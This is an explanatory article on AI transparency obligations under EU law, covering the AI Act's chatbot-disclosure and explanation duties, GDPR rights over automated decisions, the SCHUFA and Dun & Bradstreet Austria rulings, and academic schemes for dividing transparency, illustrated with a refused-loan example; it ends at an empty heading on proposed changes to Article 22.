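# Transparency obligations for AI systems: explaining decisions, and disclosing data, workings, governance and the use of AI

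## What a transparency obligation is

A transparency obligation for artificial intelligence (AI) is a duty to tell someone that an AI system is in use, how it works, what data went into it, how its makers manage its risks, or why it produced a particular result. Legislatures impose such duties by statute, regulators explain them in guidance, and international bodies recommend them in statements of principle. They apply to the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them, such as banks, employers and public agencies. Many of the duties now in force come from the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the European Commission calls the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide.

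The Commission argues that rules are needed because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a prediction or decision. This makes it hard to tell whether someone applying for a job or a public benefit has lost out unfairly.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose AI principles many later laws drew on, says in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* that the term "transparency" "carries multiple meanings". It separates telling people that AI is in use, helping them understand how a system is developed and operates, and explaining a particular outcome to the people it affects. Laws now also require disclosure of training data and of how an organisation manages risk. A company can fully meet one of these five obligations without meeting any of the others.

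### The six parts

Because the demands differ so much, it helps to take each obligation apart before asking whether anybody has met it. Six questions do the job: who must disclose, what, to whom, when, in what form, and who checks. The table puts them to two duties in the AI Act. One is the rule that a chatbot must not pass for a person, from the European Commission's *Article 50* page. The other is the right to have a decision explained, from the European Commission's *Article 86* page. ("Provider" and "deployer" are the Act's words for, roughly, the maker and the professional user of a system.)

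| Part | Chatbot notice, Article 50(1) | Explanation of a decision, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | The provider | The deployer |
| What | That the person is dealing with an AI system | The system's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements |
| To whom | People who interact with the system | The person the decision affects |
| When | At the first interaction, at the latest | The article sets no deadline |
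| In what form | Clear, distinguishable and accessible | "Clear and meaningful" |
| Who checks | A national authority or the EU's AI Office | The same bodies, though the article names none |

The gap in the right-hand column matters because a duty with no deadline leaves room to stall, and a duty whose form is only "meaningful" leaves someone, ultimately a court, to decide what that means. The audience matters too, since a technical file that satisfies an inspector is useless to a person who wants to know why a bank turned them down. Some disclosures are meant only for software to read, such as the marks that Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to put on their output.

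### A refused loan and a chatbot

Suppose a lender refuses someone's application for a consumer loan. It does so on the output of a scoring model, which it bought from a specialist company. The lender's website also has a customer-service chatbot. The lender's own staff put that together, on top of a general-purpose language model that a third company makes, and the lender runs it under its own name. Several parties now have questions:

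- The applicant wants to know why the lender said no, and what would have changed the answer.
- The lender wants to know how accurate the scores are, and for which applicants they tend to be wrong.
- A rights holder, such as a novelist or a newspaper, wants to know whether the language model learned from their work.
- A regulator wants to know how the companies assessed the risks, who was responsible and what has gone wrong so far.
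- The public wants to know whether a person or a machine is answering in the chat window.

A list of the websites used to train the language model would interest the novelist but be of no use to the applicant. Consumer groups have pressed the applicant's position more than any other. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who cannot see why an algorithm decided against them cannot challenge a discriminatory or mistaken decision.

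The lender owes the applicant an account of a model it did not build, so what it can say about the model's workings depends on what the seller has told it. Much of the law on transparency is about this chain, in which one company relies on another's disclosures to make its own.

### Models, systems and who is who

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system under the Act as a "machine-based system" that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This would cover software that learned to compute credit scores from old loans, but not normally a spreadsheet formula that someone typed in by hand.

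An AI model is the part of an AI system that makes inferences. The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" alone. The explanatory recital given on the subject at artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, says only that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) defines both terms more exactly for today's neural networks. A model consists of its architecture (the layout of the computation) and its trained parameters (the numbers adjusted by training), while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

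The same paper traces most legal definitions back to the OECD and finds that successive revisions made the ambiguity worse. This ambiguity matters in practice because who owes which obligations can depend on whether somebody changed the model or the system around it. The lender changes the system around the model if it raises the score an applicant needs for approval, and changes the model itself if it retrains it on its own customers' records.

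Training data is the data developers use to fit those parameters. In this case, it consists of records of past borrowers and whether they repaid. The Act uses the term "input data" for the data from which the finished system produces an output, here the applicant's own income and payment history. People who ask "what data did you use?" may mean either, and the two questions need different answers.

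A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A company's role depends on its relation to a particular system, so one company can hold several roles. The firm that sold the scoring model is its provider, and the lender is its deployer. The lender is both provider and deployer of the chatbot, because it built the system and put it into service for its own use, while the maker of the language model remains the provider of that model. The European Commission says in its questions and answers on Article 50 that providers must meet their duties before putting a system into service, so the lender has to build in the notice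 before the chatbot goes live.

The Act uses the phrase "affected person" but doesn't include it in its list of definitions. In Article 86, the phrase in effect covers anyone, such as the refused applicant, who is subject to a decision that a deployer makes based on a system's output and that has legal or similarly significant effects.

### How the AI Act is built

The Act sorts AI systems by their use, and the Commission describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The second covers high-risk systems, which are lawful but must meet strict requirements on documentation, logging, data quality and human oversight. The third covers systems such as chatbots and image generators, for which the law mostly requires that people know they are dealing with AI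 or its output. The Commission calls this level "transparency risk", and the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* calls it "limited risk". The lowest level covers everything else, such as spam filters and AI in video games, and adds no obligations.

A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as a lift or a toy, or a safety component of one. Or its purpose may appear in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. Credit scoring is in Annex III. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a system that turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a number to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage, which is nearly identical to the lender's scoring system. An agency that only computes scores for others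 to act on is also covered.

According to the same page, a support tool like the chatbot, by contrast, is not high-risk as long as it plays no part in the credit assessment. It can explain the terms on an application form, or even show how particular answers might affect the chance of approval. It would become high-risk if the lender began using the chatbot's inferences about customers in their scores. The levels can also overlap. Article 50 does not affect the high-risk duties, so a system that both talks to people and scores them has to meet those duties as well as Article 50's.

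General-purpose models have rules separate from the four levels because nobody can say in advance what people will use them for. The Act defines them by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently. Their providers have transparency and copyright duties, with some exceptions, and providers of models that may pose systemic risks must also assess and reduce those risks.

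National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules for most systems, and the AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces them for general-purpose models. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) expanded the Office's role. With some exceptions, it now also supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group made both, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises and order companies to explain their systems. The lender's chatbot runs on another company's model, so the national authority still supervises it. In *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the summer of 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reported that several member states had not yet appointed authorities for certain AI systems.

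Fines have a ceiling that is either a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* sets these limits:

- €35 million or 7% for using or selling a banned system;
- €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties of providers and deployers, including all of Article 50;
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

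The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets a separate maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models, also €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission itself imposes this fine and must find intent or negligence. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is 3%, or €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure is the maximum.

National law mostly sets the penalties for ignoring a request for an explanation, because Article 86 is not among the provisions whose breach carries a fine of up to €15 million. Where the AI Office supervises the system, however, the 2026 amendment lets the Office fine a breach of any applicable provision.

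### What applies when

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply at different times. The 2026 regulation, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, moved several of the dates. Parliament and Council explained that the technical standards for high-risk systems and the national arrangements for supervising and certifying these systems were late. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the amendment left the core obligations unchanged and mainly gave companies more time. Most of the dates below are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*; the special terms for products already on sale come from other articles.

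| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including Article 50, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026; a new ban on AI systems that make sexual imagery without consent or child sexual abuse material |
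| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I |

Generative systems launched since 2 August 2026 had no extra time and had to mark their output from the start.

In December 2026, the lender's chatbot must already identify itself as a machine, and the high-risk duties for the scoring system are a year away. Article 86, which gives the applicant a right to an explanation, belongs to a chapter that has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. On a plain reading, the applicant probably cannot use Article 86 yet and has to rely on other EU law, mainly data protection law.

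They may have to wait longer than that. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. The law firm Orrick reads the provision the same way in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A scoring system sold in 2026 and not significantly changed could stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as the lender uses it. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

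The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, but states such as California and Colorado have passed their own laws, which differ in subject, definitions and dates. A company operating across the US has to work out its duties state by state, whereas in the EU it can start from one text.

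## How the five demands differ

The five demands differ in what must be explained or disclosed, to whom, and why. This division is one useful scheme among several, and the AI Act does not sort its duties this way.

| Demand | Object | Main audience | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | The reasons for one particular outcome | The affected person, or whoever reviews the decision | To understand, contest or correct the outcome |
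| Data transparency | The data a model learned from, and where it came from | Rights holders, people whose records are in the data, researchers | To enforce rights and look for gaps or bias |
| Algorithmic transparency | How a system works in general, how well it performs, where it fails | Deployers, auditors, regulators | To decide whether and how to use the system |
| Governance transparency | How an organisation assesses and manages risk, who is responsible, what has gone wrong | Regulators, the public | To hold the organisation to account |
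| Communication transparency | The fact that AI is involved | Anyone dealing with an AI system or with content made by one | To decide how far to trust it |

Explainability and algorithmic transparency are easy to confuse because both concern how inputs become outputs. Algorithmic transparency describes how the system works in general, such as a lender's model weighing missed payments heavily, while explainability covers a particular outcome, such as the lender refusing an applicant because of a payment missed in March. Data transparency concerns only training data, so the lender's file on the applicant belongs with the explanation of the decision.

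### Testing the demands on the lender

If the demands are really separate, a company should be able to meet one and fail another.

A lender might buy a simple scoring formula that starts everyone at 500 points, adds 2 for every €1,000 of yearly income and subtracts 60 for every missed payment. The lender approves anyone with at least 560, and the seller publishes the complete, correct formula. An applicant who earns €40,000 and has never missed a payment calculates a score of 580, applies and is refused, and cannot tell why from the formula. The lender's file wrongly includes a missed payment by someone else with the same name, which lowers the score to 520. Most real models are harder to read than this one, but a simpler model would not have helped, because the applicant lacked a fact about their own case.

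To explain the refusal properly, the lender would tell the applicant that their file shows one missed payment, and that without it they would have scored 580 and been approved. The applicant could check this and dispute it. They would still know nothing about the past borrowers whose records the seller used to set the 60-point penalty for a missed payment, or about whether the seller had any right to use those records. The seller could keep all of that secret without making the explanation any worse.

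The chatbot opens by telling customers that they are talking to an AI system. That is enough for communication transparency, and it would be enough even if the chatbot got half its answers about interest rates wrong. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) similarly pointed out that the draft AI Act required the provider to reveal that the system was artificial but let the provider choose what else to tell people about it.

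A lender can disclose how it governs an AI system without being able to explain the system's decisions, and the reverse is also possible. It could publish its whole risk policy, name the executive responsible and list every incident of the past year, while using a neural network whose individual loan refusals nobody on the staff can explain. A small credit union that uses a formula simple enough to print in a leaflet could explain every refusal but have no written risk policy.

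In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the documents. They write that an organisation can do three things separately and by different means: tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, explain to auditors how the system turns inputs into outputs, and give access to information about the model and its training data.

### Where the boundaries blur

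Separate disclosures can draw on the same facts. Suppose the seller's old loan records listed customers on an agreed payment holiday as having defaulted. The model learned to penalise payment holidays, and the lender refuses an applicant who once took one. "You took a payment holiday" is a true but poor explanation of the refusal, because the fault lies in the training data, and an applicant who isn't told about it will argue about the wrong thing. A good answer to the explainability demand therefore has to include some data transparency in this case.

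Other overlaps are milder. An incident report covers how a system failed and how the company handled the failure, so it serves both algorithmic and governance transparency. An error rate for self-employed applicants describes the system in general, but a self-employed applicant may find it the most useful information in the file. Because one document can answer several questions, it helps to classify demands by the question someone is asking.

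### Other ways of dividing the subject

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, split transparency into traceability, explainability and communication in its 2019 ethics guidelines. As summarised by PANELFIT, a European research project, traceability means documenting the datasets, labelling, algorithms and the system's decisions, so that someone can later find out why a decision was wrong. The payment-holiday problem was of this kind. Traceability is the group's most useful addition, because organisations can't disclose records they didn't keep. The other two parts each cover more than one of the five demands. "Explainability" includes a company's reasons for deploying a system, and "communication" includes the system's accuracy and limitations as well as telling people that a machine is answering.

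Official documents have not settled on one scheme. Genovesi and colleagues compared seven of them, published between 2019 and 2024, including those guidelines, the AI Act, and texts from the standards bodies ISO and IEEE. They asked 24 questions about each, such as whether it linked transparency to training data or named regulators as an audience. At least two researchers rated each document, and the wider group settled disagreements. No two documents had fully compatible conceptions of transparency. All seven held that disclosure should depend on the audience, but only the AI Act and one German specification clearly treated public authorities as an audience. This was a pilot study of a hand-picked set, and several ratings were "unclear", though the documents' vagueness was itself one of the findings.

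Words cause some of the trouble. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, object to "algorithmic transparency" as a name for the whole subject. They point to a report on the topic that listed seven things to address, of which only one was the algorithm; the rest included data, goals, compliance and usage. They prefer "AI transparency" for the broad idea. They also list six matters that research on explaining models tends to leave out:

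- ownership and trade secrets;
- the risk that people will game a system they can see into;
- how much users understand about data and algorithms;
- the words and metaphors that companies use to describe a system;
- the murky trade in consumer data;
- personalised results, which make unfair patterns hard for a supervisor to spot.

These are mostly reasons why disclosure fails, so they complement the five demands. *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, a later chapter by Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023), reworks the list into explanation, mediation (the form in which the information reaches people), literacy and legal trade-offs. On literacy, the chapter warns that if policy relies on people educating themselves about AI, the work of scrutiny shifts from companies and authorities to individual users. Cookie banners are a fair precedent, as the chapter cites research in which people found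 the amount of information overwhelming and ignored it.

Philosophers also use "transparency" in a sense close to the opposite of the legal one. *Varieties of Transparency* (Andrada, Clowes and Smart) distinguishes seeing into a system from seeing through it. A tool is transparent in use when the user stops noticing it and attends only to the task, as a practised driver does with a steering wheel. A chatbot can be transparent in this sense even if users cannot see into it at all. The two kinds of transparency can also conflict, since a notice that "you are talking to an AI system" makes the user notice the tool again. Under seeing into, the paper includes a system's energy use, the labour behind it, and its effects on users' own abilities, such as the effect of constant GPS use on sense of direction. The five demands have no obvious place for these topics, so they are probably not exhaustive.

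In the study of government, David Heald distinguishes nominal from effective transparency (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025, *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*). Transparency is nominal when information is published but its audience cannot understand or use it. An organisation can even hide things by releasing so much that nobody finds the part that matters. Each of the five demands can be met only nominally, for example with an explanation written in jargon or a 300-page risk policy that commits the company to nothing.

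Companies that want a checklist can use ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), international standard 12792, which was published in November and is also a European standard. It defines "information elements" and relates them to different stakeholders' aims. arc42's *ISO/IEC 12792*, a summary from a software-architecture project, describes it as a way to help teams decide which information about the model, system, data, lifecycle, governance or context of use should go to which group. That makes it usable as a list of options and a shared vocabulary, and closer to practice than most of the academic schemes. But the taxonomy only lists what a company could disclose, and how much the lender owes its applicant still depends on the law.

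### Opening the records or telling people about them

Busuioc and colleagues see a more serious problem than untidy vocabulary. They think lawmakers have replaced an older meaning of transparency, in which an institution lets outsiders inspect its minutes, transcripts and datasets, with a newer one, in which it keeps the records closed and gives outsiders an account of them. They call this a "logic of communication" (distinct from communication transparency), and they object that the party under scrutiny writes the account and nobody outside checks it. Their precedent is the European Central Bank, which resisted releasing raw information when critics pressed it to be more open, arguing that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it.

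They found the same pattern in the draft AI Act. A provider could meet its duty to inform the users of a high-risk system by giving them instructions and statistics about its outputs, without revealing how the system worked inside. Authorities could demand source code and training data, but had to keep what they learned confidential. The complaint that affected people have no right to information no longer holds, because the adopted Act gives them one in Article 86. The deeper complaint still applies, because the deployer writes the explanation that Article 86 requires.

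Critics usually reply that raw disclosure informs hardly anyone. Joshua Kroll and co-authors, whom Busuioc and colleagues quote, hold that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient, and that it can help tax cheats game the systems that choose whom to audit. Other critics say the relevant line is very hard to find. The leaflet formula supports them, since even a short and complete publication left the applicant uninformed.

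Busuioc and colleagues accept that lay people may learn little from a disclosed model, but argue that journalists, researchers and campaign groups can examine it for them and publicise problems. When the model is secret, these groups have to reverse-engineer it, and many problems stay hidden. Their main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and the state took thousands of children into care. Officials told people who challenged the system that it was impossible to access its inputs.

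Both sides have a point, and they are largely talking about different audiences. An applicant needs an account in plain words. To keep that account accurate, someone independent must be able to check it against the system it describes, such as a journalist with a published model or an inspector with a confidential copy.

Söderlund (2025), in *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, separates transparency for individuals from transparency for oversight bodies, and argues that enforcement of EU technology law depends mainly on the latter. Individuals get limited rights, whereas market surveillance authorities and the AI Office can see nearly everything they need. She uses the term "qualified transparency" for deep disclosure to a designated third party and not to the public. This avoids the gaming problem and protects trade secrets, but it depends entirely on the oversight bodies. Söderlund is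 wary of that, and cites a European Parliament assessment in which 21 data protection authorities reported that they lacked the staff, money or equipment to do their jobs. Understaffed authorities need others to tell them where to look, which is a good argument for keeping some of the disclosure public.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raised a more basic objection to both open records and written accounts in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). Seeing a system doesn't mean understanding it, and understanding it doesn't give anyone the power to change it. A system may also change while people are studying it. Larsson and Heintz adopt their advice to examine the people and institutions a system connects as well as its inner workings. In the lender's case, an auditor could understand the scoring model perfectly and still miss why people are refused, if the causes are a careless credit bureau, a cut-off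 that a committee raised last spring and staff who never overrule the score.

Murray-Rust and colleagues call transparency "meaningful" only if it is technically possible to produce, connects with the lives of the people concerned and gives them some way to act. By that standard, an applicant gains very little from learning about the wrong entry in their file if they have nowhere to send a correction.

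### Transparency as answerability

*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) is the most exact recent attempt to tie transparency to an audience. It treats transparency as relative to a person rather than as a property of the system. A system is transparent to someone to the degree that it can answer the questions that person legitimately needs to ask.

In their notation, a role is a triple ⟨Q, S, V⟩. Q is the set of questions that someone in the role legitimately needs answered, S is what that person knows about how the process is built, and V is what they can read in the logs and screens of the running system. A question is defined by its possible answers, and it is settled when what the person knows and can read fits exactly one of them. Questions about structure ("what criteria do you use?") depend on S, and questions about a particular case ("which of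 them counted against me?") depend on V. The system is transparent to the role if S and V together settle every question in Q.

An accurate explanation of a model explains a decision to an applicant only if the applicant also knows that nothing else influenced the decision. Suppose an applicant can see six factors that feed into a credit decision, but nobody has disclosed a seventh influence, such as a loan officer's override. The applicant is not justified in concluding that the six factors explain the refusal, because the undisclosed influence could have caused it.

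The researchers tested this on a municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool. They interviewed recruiters, managers, technical staff and the provider for more than ten hours, mapped how information moved through the hiring process, and compared three ways of integrating the tool. One question a recruiter must answer is whether a candidate meets the criteria. Recruiters could answer it before the tool arrived and under the lightest integration. They could only partly answer it when the tool's ranking fed into the selection meeting. When the ranking replaced the meeting, they could not answer it for candidates the tool had ranked too low. The tool was the same in all three cases, so a certificate for the tool would not have shown the difference.

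The older process also fell short, because someone hearing an appeal could not tell from the records whether staff had followed the procedure. The hiring meetings left little except personal notes. Building the tool more deeply into the process made it partly possible to check this. However, outsourced human workers scored some candidates, and none of the tool's screens or outputs showed which ones. After the assessment, the municipality began logging its informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates humans had scored.

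This is one case, and Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that the municipality paid for the assessment, though not for the research. The definition also deliberately leaves out comprehension, so a system can count as transparent to a candidate who cannot understand any of the answer. It therefore does not close Heald's gap between nominal and effective transparency. The method also does not determine which questions are legitimate. Brännström and colleagues take those from people's existing rights and duties, and the lender's applicant would have to look for theirs in the law.

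## The right to an explanation of an automated decision

The usual legal argument for explaining automated decisions starts from the right to contest them:

1. People may contest automated decisions that seriously affect them.
2. They cannot contest a decision well without knowing the reasons for it.
3. So whoever makes the decision owes them the reasons.

The conclusion follows only if a right to do something includes a right to whatever one needs to do it effectively, an assumption EU courts readily accept. The argument supports giving people only the reasons they need to object, which would rarely require disclosing a model's source code, and it covers only decisions they have a right to contest.

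### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

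Articles 13 to 15 place duties to inform on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to process the personal data. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. All three require the controller to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decision, together with its significance and expected consequences. A right to "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles.

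Academic lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not. They said that recitals are not binding, and that a company gives an Article 13 notice when it collects the data, before there is a decision to explain. The notice can therefore give only a general description, and the same words in Article 15 presumably meant the same thing. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it must enable that person to exercise their rights, including the right to contest the decision.

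Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that scholars still disagree, and that some courts took a narrow view. An appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the weights that its system gave to each factor across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. Such averages may not fit an individual case. In Górski's example, a model gives income 50% of the weight in general, but a particular applicant fails because of their credit history.

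### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 covers only decisions that are solely automated, but in lending one company often computes the score and another decides whether to lend. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer who had failed to get credit because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, asked for the logic behind the score and for the deletion of the data. SCHUFA relied on this split between scoring and lending, arguing, as the National Law Review describes it, that any harm came from the lender's independent decision.

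The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. It held that computing the score is an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The Court was worried that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant would have to ask the lender about a calculation it usually knows little about, and the agency that did the calculation would not have to explain it.

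The "draws strongly" test is imprecise. It surely covers a lender whose staff overrule the score only once in a thousand cases, but probably not one whose staff treat the score as one document among several, and in that case the GDPR does not guarantee the applicant an explanation. Because the test depends on what staff do with the score, a company gains little by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal.

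### The €10 phone contract

SCHUFA settled when a score counts as a decision, but not what the person may learn about it. That question reached the CJEU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused CK, a woman in Austria, a new or extended contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment indicated that she could not afford it. The company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria had carried out the assessment.

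CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient. CK could not tell from that phrase which facts had counted against her, or by how much, so she could not work out how the company had arrived at her score.

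Her victory became final and enforceable, and got her nothing. Dun & Bradstreet supplied no further information. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, refused to do so because it thought the company had already said enough. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna now had to determine exactly what the company must hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed four things as a minimum:

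- the personal data that the company had used to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in a certain age band gets the same number of points.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check these answers, for which she would need other people's results from the same calculation, covering the six months before and after her own score. According to the opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* by the Court's adviser, Richard de la Tour (2024), the expert asked for at least 25 comparable profiles with the names left in, which would have exposed those people's data.

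The information that Dun & Bradstreet had given CK, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company had given her false information. It reasoned that the right of access would be worthless if controllers could do this undetected.

CK's situation is also perhaps the best available evidence that people need to know the reasons for a decision in order to contest it. She had received an explanation of sorts, but it would only have allowed her to argue that she deserved a contract because her score was excellent.

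### What the Court required

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation", both of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The Court reasoned that the information is mainly meant to let people use their rights under Article 22(3), and that those rights would not fully protect someone who could not understand the reasons for a decision before objecting to it. The Court also compared translations of "meaningful", which is closer to "useful" in the Dutch text and to "significant" in the Spanish, and held that the information must be all of these.

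The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" mattered for CK because Dun & Bradstreet could not satisfy the duty by describing equal weighting if some other process had produced the result that the phone operator saw. If the Vienna court confirmed that the two results differed, the company would have to explain the difference, and CK could also demand the profile that the operator had received.

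The Court then held that a controller cannot comply just by handing over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step of the process in detail, because the GDPR requires information to be concise and intelligible. A controller also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining it.

This is quite different from the expert's list. The expert thought that CK could understand her profile only if she had the formula and all the values, so that she could recalculate the score. The Court had in mind someone who could follow the reasons for the score. The judgment does not forbid disclosing a formula, though, and the lender could sensibly include its points formula in an explanation because the formula is fairly simple.

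The Court suggested that for credit profiles, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The lender could tell the applicant that they would have been approved without the missed payment. It could add that with the missed payment on file, they would have needed an income of €60,000 instead of €40,000. Both are counterfactual explanations, which several methods can compute.

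A single "what if" explanation might not be enough, because the Court also required that people be able to understand which of their personal data the controller used. A lender that mentioned the missed payment but not its use of the applicant's postcode would risk failing that requirement. If the missed payment was somebody else's, the applicant relies on a separate part of Article 15, the right to see the personal data and check that it is correct.

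The Court requires the explanation to be true but does not clearly entitle the person to the means of proving that an explanation is false. Richard de la Tour had proposed that the information must let the person verify "an objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) reads the judgment as affirming his opinion, and on most points it does, but the Court did not repeat this test. Someone in CK's position may notice a contradiction as glaring as hers, but most people would probably miss an error in a plausible explanation.

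The Court ruled that a controller cannot decide for itself to withhold information because it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and determines how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. An authority that sees the secret material can also compare it with what the company told the customer. Arthur Cox advises companies to have a simple explanation ready, partly to avoid disclosing technical information. That should help applicants too, provided the explanation is accurate.

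### Consumer credit and Article 86

The GDPR leaves out people whose case a human genuinely decided with the help of a score. Two newer laws cover them. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, gives consumers a right to an explanation whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. As Górski points out, this condition is much easier to meet than the GDPR's "solely", and it avoids the argument over who relied on whose score. Consumers may also express their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Member states had to apply the directive's rules through national laws from 20 November 2026. The directive would probably not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract is not a credit agreement.

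Article 86 of the AI Act covers many more kinds of decision, including hiring, education and public benefits.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | The controller, which may be the credit agency | The lender | The deployer |
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
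| What the person learns | The logic involved, its significance and its consequences | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | The role of the AI system in the decision procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
| Since when | May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | Probably not before 2 December 2027 |

Article 86 also requires that the person consider the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The wording makes this condition depend on the person's own belief, so it should not be hard to satisfy.

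The explanation has two parts. The first, "the role of the AI system", would show a loan applicant whether the score decided the outcome, set a threshold or was only available for a loan officer to consult. The second, "the main elements of the decision", concerns the decision as a whole, so it ought to include factors that an account of the scoring model alone would miss, such as a cut-off that a committee raised or an officer's own doubts about the application. However, Article 86 does not mention the system's logic, and a deployer could try to comply by saying only "the system ranked you low, and we rejected low-ranked candidates".

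Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring because the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. "To the extent" could also mean that Article 86 fills any gaps the directive leaves, such as explaining the AI system's exact role to an applicant. Since Dun & Bradstreet, the same clause presumably also excludes most solely automated decisions from Article 86. The article would then be most useful where a person decides with a machine's help and no other law requires an explanation, such as when a recruiter reads a ranking and then picks the candidates.

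Article 86 probably has no practical effect yet, because the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The list in Annex III does not make a system high-risk by itself, and the classification rules exempt some of the systems on it. A claimant could still argue that the list is already part of the Act and identifies the systems well enough. If Article 86 has no effect yet, a rejected job applicant whose recruiter used a ranking tool but made the final choice personally may have no EU right to an explanation for another year, while a refused borrower has two possible routes to one.

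### Proposed changes to Article 22

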